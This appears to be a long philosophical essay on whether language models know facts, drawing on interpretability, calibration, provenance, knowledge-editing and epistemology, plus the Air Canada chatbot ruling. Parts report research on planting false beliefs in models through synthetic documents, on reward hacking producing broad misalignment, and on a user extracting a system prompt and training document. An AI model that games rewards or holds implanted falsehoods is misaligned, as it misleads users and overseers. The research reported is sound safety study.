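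Knowing which methods a library contains is more like knowing facts than like tracing a star, so a better comparison is with three young people whom Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described in 1997. All three had damage to the hippocampus from early in life, in one case from birth. They couldn't reliably recall what they had done that day, and they got lost in familiar places. Yet they went to ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and had average or low-average knowledge of facts. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola replied in 1998 that the three may have kept enough memory for events to learn facts in the usual way. Even so, they can hardly have remembered learning most of what they knew, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that they didn't know it.

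People may not need such memories to sense what they know, either. In 1986, Arthur Shimamura and Squire asked people with amnesia factual questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, had them judge how likely they were to recognize it. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which usually follows years of heavy drinking, judged poorly, but other amnesic patients did as well as healthy people. Many of the facts dated from before the patients' illness, so some memory of learning them may have survived. Still, the result suggests that amnesia alone doesn't destroy the sense Sloan describes.

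In healthy people, the memory of learning tends to fade as knowledge becomes secure. In 1997, Martin Conway and colleagues found that successful psychology students, tested soon after a lecture course, often said they remembered learning an answer. Months later, they more often said they just knew it. Apparent memories can also be false. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott played people lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and many later claimed to remember hearing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. A programmer who has seen `first` and `last` many times could likewise falsely remember seeing `second`.

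Remembering how one learned a fact is therefore a useful check on knowledge but not part of it, and people have other checks. A model that can't remember its training could still know things, but it would need some other way to distinguish what it has learned from what merely sounds right.

### Names that a model recognizes

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sense of familiarity in small models from Google and Meta. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched the model's internal activity for features, like those in the study of Haiku's addition, that were active for one group of names and not the other. They scored each feature by

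s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known names for which the feature is active, and f_unknown is the share of unknown ones. A score near 1 marks a feature that responds almost only to known names. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. The known-name feature was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 assistant, it declined to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown.

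The researchers found these features in a model with only the first stage of training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the assistant. Further training seems to have put an existing kind of recognition to use. But when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Sloan can notice that a method feels unfamiliar and say so, whereas in Gemma the signal influenced the answers more than the model's reports about its own knowledge.

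In 2025, Anthropic described a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model declines to answer. In conversations with users, the features that lead Haiku to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Michael Batkin's name was unfamiliar, so Haiku apologized when asked which sport he plays, but it answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, Haiku assigned Batkin a sport, apparently at random.

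The circuit can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku eventually declined to answer. It had apparently recognized his name and answered as if it also knew his papers. Nobody has traced the invented Ruby methods, but they may have the same explanation, since a model can train on a lot of text about a library without learning all its methods.

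People make this kind of mistake too. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems, then showed them new problems with the same numbers but a different operation. The familiar numbers made people more likely to think, at a glance, that they already knew the answer. Sloan's check is better than Haiku's partly because it applies to the method rather than the library.

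### How often models should have declined

A model could do without memories of learning if its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. A model is *calibrated* when, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. According to *CalibraRL* (2026), accuracy generally rises with confidence, but models are often overconfident. The paper also separates the probability that a particular answer is right from the probability that the model knows the answer. Familiarity with Karpathy's name bears on the probability that the model knows the answer. A model that also estimated whether its particular answer was right might have detected that nothing connected him with the paper it had named.

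Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has an index for factual questions that runs from −100 to 100 and gives models a better score for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Later versions of the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, list GPT-5.5 at 20 with 57% of its answers correct, and then Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 with 67% correct, with GPT-6 Astra in the lead at 44.

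The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 must have been wrong about 37% of the time and Fable 5.1 about 24%. Fable can't have declined more than about 9% of the questions. When it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly three times in four. A model can avoid wrong answers by hardly ever answering. On the page that lists Fable's score, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate of invention for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which gave a wrong answer in only 1% of the cases where it didn't give a right one.

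These questions are about facts rather than code. For code, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues found in 2024 that at least 5.2% of the software packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models, didn't exist. The models they tested are now long out of date.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer more often when it should. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a model for answering factual questions when it knew the answer and abstaining when it didn't, since tests that count only right answers reward guessing. The model made fewer confident errors, and its accuracy on the questions it knew stayed about the same. This practice made up only about 3% of the reward-based training.

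Sloan was right that models would keep inventing methods, but the evidence is against his view that only a model that lives in the world can reduce this much. The Beam model didn't live in the world any more after this training than before. A coding assistant can also run its own suggestion, read Ruby's error message and try something else. Sloan might see that as a small step towards living in the world, but it doesn't require the assistant to remember learning Ruby.

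### Where an answer came from

People can sometimes look up what a model can't remember about its training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training text. The training text for one of these models contains about 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear there word for word, keeps the most unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

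When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for instance, the tool found the same words in its training text and displayed the pages. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such pages as the model's equivalent of the source Sally has forgotten. A match doesn't show that a document caused the answer, and it isn't evidence that the answer is true. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages that worded it differently.

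Exact matching also works badly for code, because programmers choose their own variable names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces, which may occur in many unrelated programs.

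Invented methods might be easier to catch, because the search engine behind OLMoTrace can count how often a phrase occurs. If a method's name never occurs in the training text, the model can't have learned it there. This is close to Sloan's check, except that someone other than the model holds the record. The count would give some false alarms in Ruby, where a program can create methods while it runs. Rails, for example, lets a programmer look up a customer with a method named after any column in a database, so a working method may have a name that nobody has written before.

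A model's internal states also contain some information about where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built prompts that forced three models either to recall a name from training or to read it in the prompt. They removed every mention of the name from a Wikipedia passage if the model could recall it, and left the name in if it couldn't. A classifier using the model's internal states could tell recalling from reading with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65, so differences in wording explain only part of this result.

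This is a very coarse kind of source memory. It could help a programmer distinguish a method the model had just read in a manual from one it supplied from its weights, but it couldn't identify which manual the model had trained on. The researchers also found that answers from the right source could still be wrong, just as a person can clearly remember reading something false.

### Traces of training that a model can report

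Models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of particular behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing the behaviour in words. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models trained on gambles called themselves risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, making small changes to them. All replies from models trained on risky choices counted as self-aware, compared with 85% for models trained to write insecure code and 56% or 66% for models trained to get a user to say a secret word, depending on the word.

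They produced nearly the same results by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. Lindsey takes a similar finding as a sign that models know their tendencies partly by introspection. A less exciting explanation is that anything that pushes a model towards risk may affect both which gamble it chooses and how it describes itself. The results with insecure code don't show which explanation is right. Patterns for one behaviour had little effect on reports about the other, so any awareness seems to be narrow.

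Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that would be harder to sum up in one word. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. One of them, called Macbeth, was shopping for a flat. Each option o had five features, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight ω between −100 and 100. Macbeth always chose the option with the higher total

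ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

The training examples contained the character's choices but never the weights he gave each feature. The models learned to choose as he would. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each feature, they gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. Models without this training did little or no better than chance. Practice at reporting the weights for other characters raised the correlations to about 0.75.

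So the models had extracted general information from examples that they weren't shown again. But they were speaking in the role of Macbeth, and describing his taste in flats doesn't require introspection. A reader who had followed his choices through a long novel could do it too.

It is less clear that models know much about their ordinary behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. In a broader test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models how often they would show nine kinds of behaviour in different situations, such as abandoning a right answer when a user objects. The correlation between the models' answers and what they did was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking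 them about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. The largest models showed no more knowledge of themselves in particular than the smaller ones.

These results are compatible with Betley's. A model may be able to name one strong tendency that recent training has given it, yet be unable to predict when it will give in to a user. Neither ability involves remembering the training. The amnesic patient K.C., whom Endel Tulving studied, couldn't recall a single event from his life, and an accident had changed his personality. Yet his description of his own character agreed fairly well with his mother's description of him as he was after the accident.

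In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 produced something that looked more like a memory of training. Richard Weiss was trying to get the model to reveal its system prompt when it recited parts of what it called a "soul overview", which described Claude's character and values. He recovered a text of about 14,000 tokens. Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss had Claude generate the text ten times and found almost no differences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used to train Claude. She said that most of the recovered versions were fairly faithful but not always completely accurate.

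Weiss had reason to be suspicious before she confirmed it, because earlier Claude models had invented sections of their system prompts. Repetition alone wouldn't have settled the matter, since a model can give the same wrong name for itself ten times in a row. Repetition of a text this long is stronger evidence, because an invented document would probably change each time. But Claude's own description of the text added very little evidence.

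Reciting a text is also different from remembering learning it. Many adults can recite a nursery rhyme without knowing who taught it to them. People at Anthropic had called the document the "soul doc", and Askell thought Claude had picked up the name, but the name is a fact about the document's origin, not a memory of learning it. Anthropic published an official version in January 2026, which ran to more than 35,000 tokens according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). If a user now pastes that version into the context window and Claude says it recognizes it, Claude may be recognizing the text or only repeating what people have written about it since.

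### Notes in a hotel room

Many assistants now save notes between conversations, but these may not give them the past that Sloan says they lack. He compares having such notes to waking up in a hotel room and finding a pad full of notes that you don't remember writing. You would probably trust them, but you would rely on them much as you would on a letter from someone else.

Notes can still partly substitute for memory. If an assistant tries `second`, gets an error and saves a note about it, it can avoid the mistake next week. The note will be more useful if it gives the date and the version of Ruby, because the method may work in a project that uses Rails. Roynard complains that many systems treat stored facts and stored experiences too similarly. One database for AI agents gives general facts a half-life of 69 days, although facts don't become less true when nobody looks at them. He wants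 systems to keep a fact together with its source until better evidence replaces it, and to let most records of events fade. An assistant with such notes could say where it learned something more often than Sally could.

But it could do so only for what it had learned since the notes began. Software writes the notes while people use the model, after the training that gave it most of its information. Developers could add a list of the documents they used in training, but the model would be learning about its training by reading, as Lingens learned about his life from a biography. Even if the list included the manual for Ruby's lists, it wouldn't show whether the model got `first` from the manual or from one of the many programs that use it.

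## Facts put into a model by editing or retraining

A model learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris from text by people who knew where the tower was, though it has no record of learning this. Engineers can also write a claim directly into a model's weights, whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the edited model may give the same right answer as a model that learned it from ordinary text, but some theories of knowledge treat the two models differently.

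Researchers mostly test these methods with falsehoods, because a model that gave a true answer might have learned it beforehand. Nobody can know a falsehood, but the tests show how closely an inserted fact can resemble one the model learned in its original training.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They first looked for where such models store facts. They gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", scrambled the internal pattern for the name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored its original internal states one at a time. Restoring the states in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often restored the answer. The researchers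 concluded that some units in these layers work like a lookup table, in which the key is a pattern for the name and the value is a pattern that encodes facts about whoever or whatever has that name.

The edit then takes three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on about fifty short random texts, each followed by the tower's name, and average the keys to get a single key, k.
2. They search for a value, v, that makes "Rome" a very probable answer to where the tower is, while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a".
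3. They change one layer's table of weights, W, so that k now returns v:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a list of numbers calculated so that the new table gives exactly v for k. The formula gives the change that disturbs the table's other entries least. After the edit, GPT-J wrote that a traveller could get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by taking a train to Rome, and that the tower was across from the Vatican.

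Meng and colleagues wanted to distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a sentence, so they checked whether an edit carried over to other wordings and left other facts alone. In a test on 2,000 false statements, the edited GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time after rewording. For related subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit about the Eiffel Tower, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary retraining on the statements did nearly as well with rewording, but the true answer for related subjects was more probable in only 10.3% of cases.

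Rewording the prompt is a fairly easy test of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, because every version still names the tower. *But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post about the editing method, reports results for prompts that don't. Given a prompt about Rome, the edited model wrote about the Colosseum as if nothing had changed, and given one about Paris, it still placed the tower there. After another edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

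Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction. Facts learned in training can have the same limit, as the example of Tom Cruise's mother showed, so this alone doesn't distinguish edited facts from learned ones. Some of the confusion also arises because the edited fact is false. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would ask whether someone had moved it and what now stood in its place, and the edit doesn't include answers to those questions.

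Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. For example, if a footballer joins a new club, his home stadium changes. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested several editing methods and found that they often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better than any of the editing methods. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edits also work less well when more steps of reasoning separate the edited fact from the question.

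*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation. If g₁ and g₂ list the changes that training on each of two facts would make to the weights, the similarity of the facts is

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The higher this number, the more likely an edit to one fact is to spread to the other, even if the two are logically unrelated or contradict each other. An edit can therefore change an unrelated fact and leave unchanged one that follows directly from the edited fact.

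### Training on invented documents

The other method, retraining, is closer to ordinary learning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false fact was true. The description settled some of the questions that the Eiffel Tower edit leaves open. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised many examples. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each invented document, which made the trained model less likely to mention the fact when nobody had asked about it.

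They did this separately for 24 false facts and compared the results with those of two other methods. One was a system prompt arguing for the fact, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. The other was AlphaEdit, a more recent way of editing weights directly.

The researchers first tested whether a model used the false fact in related tasks. One such fact was that bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models with the system prompt and models trained on documents both used the false facts widely. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often conveying only part of a fact. The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because it is designed for single statements and the researchers had to break each story into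 many of them.

The researchers then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, and edited models also did badly. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude of it. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning hardly reduced its acceptance of the false facts.

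The researchers used probes to test whether inserted facts looked like genuine ones inside the model. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the facts inserted through prompts and documents as true, and the real facts they contradicted as false. For a second probe, the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and included 20 topics on which they had inserted nothing. They trained the probe to separate truth from falsehood on all but one of these 60 items and tested it on the one left out. This probe did detect most of the inserted falsehoods.

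The results for document training depended heavily on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends (5) | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all |
| Event before the training data ends (5) | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
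| Subtle technical error (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood (9) | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes given up | Detected |

A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probe could not distinguish the most plausible false events from true ones, perhaps because nothing else in the weights conflicted with them.

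The 20 true facts matter more for knowledge. The second probe was able to class them with ordinary truths, as its task required, so a true fact that engineers put into a model doesn't have to look false inside it. It may still look different from a fact learned in the usual way, since the probe's task was to ignore that difference.

Slocum and colleagues also found that models accepted what documents said rather uncritically. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference. Even when each document opened with a warning that someone had invented it to make language models believe something false, the models accepted all but the most obvious falsehoods. The original Llama could tell that such documents were false when asked, but it didn't use this ability to resist them in training. So a model trained on newspapers is usually right largely because the newspapers are, not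 because it judges whether their claims are true.

### Belief, role-play and later learning

The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to believe it. A model that pretended consistently would also use the claim in related tasks and defend it in an argument.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that a model trained on documents asserting false facts is not just pretending to accept them. When they instructed an ordinary model to pretend that the facts were true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its answers. They also trained a model on conversations in which it was told that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. Once they removed those instructions, it no longer accepted the facts. Training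 on documents therefore seems to differ from teaching a model to pretend, though a model that never dropped the pretence would pass the same tests.

Later studies suggest that inserted beliefs can be less firmly held than they appear. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents so that it accepts whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model gave up the beliefs when someone kept challenging them.

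Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how an inserted belief affects what a model learns next. They trained models on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, then rewarded the models for doing it. Learning to cheat this way can make models misbehave more generally, and the researchers hoped the documents would prevent this. The models did describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned. An instruction during training that presented the cheating as acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents have predictable effects on later learning when they add a new association, but unpredictable effects when they contradict an old one.

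The belief in that study was about what is acceptable rather than a plain fact. Even so, a true fact that nothing in the weights contradicts, such as a recent event, seems the most likely to end up stored as if the model had learned it normally. If one does, the way it was added could still count against calling it knowledge.

### Three models and a library

Suppose a town library has just moved into the old railway station. The only other building the council considered was a disused chapel. Three copies of a language model don't yet contain this information. Developers train the first copy, the *newspaper model*, on local reports of the move. An engineer who has borrowed a book at the new library edits its location into the second, the *visitor's model*. Another engineer, who needs a fact for a demonstration, tosses a coin to choose between the station and the chapel. The result is the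 station, and the engineer edits that location into the third copy, the *coin model*.

Suppose editing has improved so much that all three models answer every question about the library equally well. Both engineers use the same program and type the same sentence, so the visitor's model and the coin model end up with identical weights, and no question or probe could distinguish them. If one of them knows where the library is and the other doesn't, the difference lies entirely in how the two models were made.

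Reliabilists could judge these cases either way, depending on which process they assess. The visitor's model and the coin model now produce their answers equally reliably, because they run the same calculation. But the coin model got its answer from a toss between two buildings, which is right only half the time. Alvin Goldman's 1979 version of reliabilism takes a belief's history into account, but he mainly had in mind processes inside the believer's head. The engineer's coin was outside the model, as the surgeon was outside Mr Truetemp, so it isn't obvious that Goldman's version covers the coin toss.

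Goldman's 1967 causal theory gives a clearer answer. It says that a person knows an empirical fact only if an appropriate causal chain connects the fact itself to her belief in it. In one of his examples, a man sees solidified lava around a mountain and concludes that it once erupted. He is right, but someone removed all the original lava, and much later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if there had been one. The eruption didn't cause the man's belief, so he doesn't know that it happened. The coin model is like this man because the library's move played no part in the coin toss, though it did lead to the newspaper reports and to the visitor's edit.

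The word "appropriate" leaves room for argument about the visitor's model. Goldman counted perception, memory and testimony as appropriate, but when a belief rests on inference, he required the believer to reconstruct the important links in the chain correctly. A newspaper reader can do this because she assumes that a reporter found out about the move and wrote it down. The visitor's model does not represent the edit that gave it the fact. But the newspaper model may not represent its reports as reports either, so a strict reading of the theory casts doubt on whether either model knows about the move.

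Nozick's tracking conditions, introduced with the platypus example, require that a belief would change if the fact were different and would survive small changes in anything else. If the council had chosen the chapel, the newspapers would have reported that and the visitor would have typed "chapel". The coin would still have landed on the station, so the coin model fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because the coin could easily have landed the other way while the library was in the station.

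| Theory | Newspaper model | Visitor's model | Coin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of answering now | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Reliability of how the answer got in | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Causal theory | Knows | Knows, if an edit is an appropriate link | Doesn't know |
| Tracking | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |

The three theories that depend on the past give the same results in this table, but they can differ if the story changes slightly. If the visitor is careless and half of her edits are wrong, her method of putting the answer into the model is unreliable. Under the causal theory, her model can still count as knowing the answer, because the library's location did cause this particular edit.

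Or suppose the owner of the station café had bribed a technician to write "station" into the visitor's model if the library went anywhere else. The bribe never came into play, so it makes no difference to the causal theory. But the model would have answered "station" wherever the library was, which seems to break Nozick's first condition. Nozick considered a similar case, in which a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but her family would have told her he was well even if he had been ill. She surely knows he is well, so Nozick added that the believer must use the same method in both situations, and seeing is a different method from hearing reports. A model's method is harder to identify, which raises the generality problem again. The model knows if its method is "relying on the visitor's edit", but not if it is "answering from the weights".

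Tracking also raises a difficulty for all three models, because their weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If the library had moved out last week, all three would still output "station". Whether this breaks Nozick's condition depends on which is closer to what happened, a different choice by the council or a second move. The difficulty is smaller for facts that rarely change, such as the capital of Mongolia. It also arises for people, such as someone who visited the library in spring and hasn't been back.

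It seems right to say that the coin model doesn't know. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust the same engineer's other edits, though not to a user who only wants to return a book. If he made a hundred edits by tossing coins, about fifty would be wrong, and no one could tell that from this answer.

Testing can also connect a lucky guess to the fact it gets right. Suppose a tester walks to the station, finds the library there, and approves the coin model for release because its answer is right. If the library had been in the chapel, she would have rejected the model. The library's location is now part of the reason the model is available to answer "station". The causal and tracking theories therefore both give more reason than before to say that the model knows where the library is, although its weights haven't changed.

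### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognize his friends, and goes on writing his philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts. In his view, Swampman recognizes nobody because he has never met anyone, and he can't mean by "house" what Davidson meant because he never learned the word.

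This goes further than denying that he has knowledge. The coin model lacks the right history for one fact, but it learned "library" and "station" from a great deal of text in the usual way, so Davidson's argument gives no special reason to think its answer is meaningless.

Many functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that present abilities are enough. Swampman can find the house, hold a conversation and correct a student's mistake, and how his brain came about would be an odd reason to deny that he understands English. This reply is most convincing for skills. If Swampman gets on a bicycle and rides away, he can ride it. The reply is less convincing for facts about the past. Swampman seems to remember Davidson's wedding, but the details are right only because the lightning happened to produce them. Anyone who thinks present abilities are also enough for knowing facts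 has to accept that the coin model knows where the library is.

Unlike Swampman, who matches his original by chance, a model copied onto another server matches its original because each number in the copy was set from the corresponding number in the original. The causal chain from the library to the first file therefore continues to the second, as it would to a photocopy of a letter. If the council had chosen the chapel, the newspaper model would have produced that answer, and so would its copy. On the causal and tracking theories, then, a copy knows a fact if and only if its original does. The same is true on reliabilism, because the two models calculate in the same way.

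Davidson's view is harder to apply. If a thing must have done its own learning, no copy has thoughts. Companies run copies of their models for users, so this would rule out nearly every assistant people have talked to. He could instead allow a copy to inherit its original's history, since his argument relies on Swampman's resemblance to him being a coincidence. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies a partial case of such inheritance, in which researchers take beliefs that one version of a model learned from documents and transfer them to another version that has already been trained as an assistant. The second version never trained on those documents, but they are still part of the reason for its answer.

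The true counterpart of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. Llama 3.3 has about 70 billion weights, each usually stored in 16 bits, so the chance of a match is one in 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion. On the present-abilities view, a model run from this file would know everything Llama knows, but on the causal theory it would know nothing about Paris or the library, at least at first. Swampman can start to learn about Davidson's house by going to the street and seeing it. Similarly, if the random model had a search tool and opened the library's web page, it could get the address from a source causally connected to the library.

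## An airline chatbot's wrong answer and what was at stake

Stakes, the last of the nurse's five parts, seem to be missing from a chatbot, although the person who relies on it may have plenty at stake. If a model sends a reader to a building that the library has left, she loses an afternoon, but the model is unaffected. A dispute over two plane tickets in British Columbia shows who can end up paying for a chatbot's mistake.

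Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which stated that the bereavement policy didn't cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

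Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly said something untrue or misleading, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

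The decision came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today noted. The chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of that month. An older chatbot with a badly written script could have made the same mistake.

The chatbot didn't know the refund rule, because what it said was false. If Air Canada had accepted late applications, the answer would have been right, but several hundred dollars of Moffatt's money would still have depended on it. Those stakes might raise the amount of evidence anyone needs to know the rule. The chatbot would still have had nothing to lose, which might mean that it can't know anything. A philosopher can accept either of these worries without the other.

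### Whether a costly mistake makes it harder to know

Stanley (2005) argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for her at the time. In his best-known example, Hannah and Sarah are driving home on a Friday with pay cheques to deposit, but the bank has a long queue. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, they have no bills to pay soon, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the other, a bill is due, their account is nearly empty, and Sarah points out that banks change their hours. Hannah then says she doesn't know. Stanley thinks she is right both times, even though in both versions she has the same memory to go on and the bank will in fact be open.

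Contextualists, such as Keith DeRose, agree that Hannah speaks truly both times, but they explain this by how the word "know" works. Like "tall", it has a standard that varies with the conversation, as when people talk about jockeys or basketball players. The stakes that matter are therefore those of the person using the word. Robin McKenna argues that Stanley's own cases are better evidence for a contextualism in which the speaker's practical interests help to set the standard. Hannah's example can't easily separate the two views because she is talking about herself, which makes her both the speaker and the supposed knower.

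The two views do differ when a customer talks about a chatbot. For a contextualist, what the customer stands to lose matters. Someone idly curious about refunds might truly say that the chatbot knows the rule, while Moffatt, about to pay for two flights, could not truly say so on the same evidence. Stanley looks instead at the chatbot's own stakes, and it seems to have none. It would never face the higher standard that Hannah faces when the bill is due, so it could know the refund rule on less evidence than a worried customer would need. That is an odd result for anyone who hoped that stakes would explain why machines don't know things. Stanley could avoid it by counting the risks to people who rely on a chatbot as the chatbot's own, much as a doctor's job makes her patients' risks partly hers, but the chatbot, unlike the doctor, hasn't accepted that responsibility.

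The traditional view is that knowledge requires the same evidence whatever the stakes, which only affect how much checking is sensible before acting. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree. They gave 4,504 people in 16 countries one of two versions of a similar story, in which Bob says he knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, although his wife has warned him that it may not be. His deposit is important in only one version. Among the 78% of participants who correctly reported whether the deposit was important, 85% said that Bob's claim was true in the low-stakes version and 82% in the high-stakes version. The difference was statistically significant at only three of the nineteen sites (in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan), and even there it was small.

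The researchers also asked whether Bob knew that the bank would be open or only thought he knew. The share who said he knew was now 63% when little was at stake and 58% when a lot was. Changing the wording of the question therefore affected people's answers much more than changing the stakes did. Stanley expected Hannah to go from knowing to not knowing, and a drop of three or five points is far smaller than that. Rose and colleagues accept that their results have little bearing on a theory of knowledge that doesn't try to match how people use the word.

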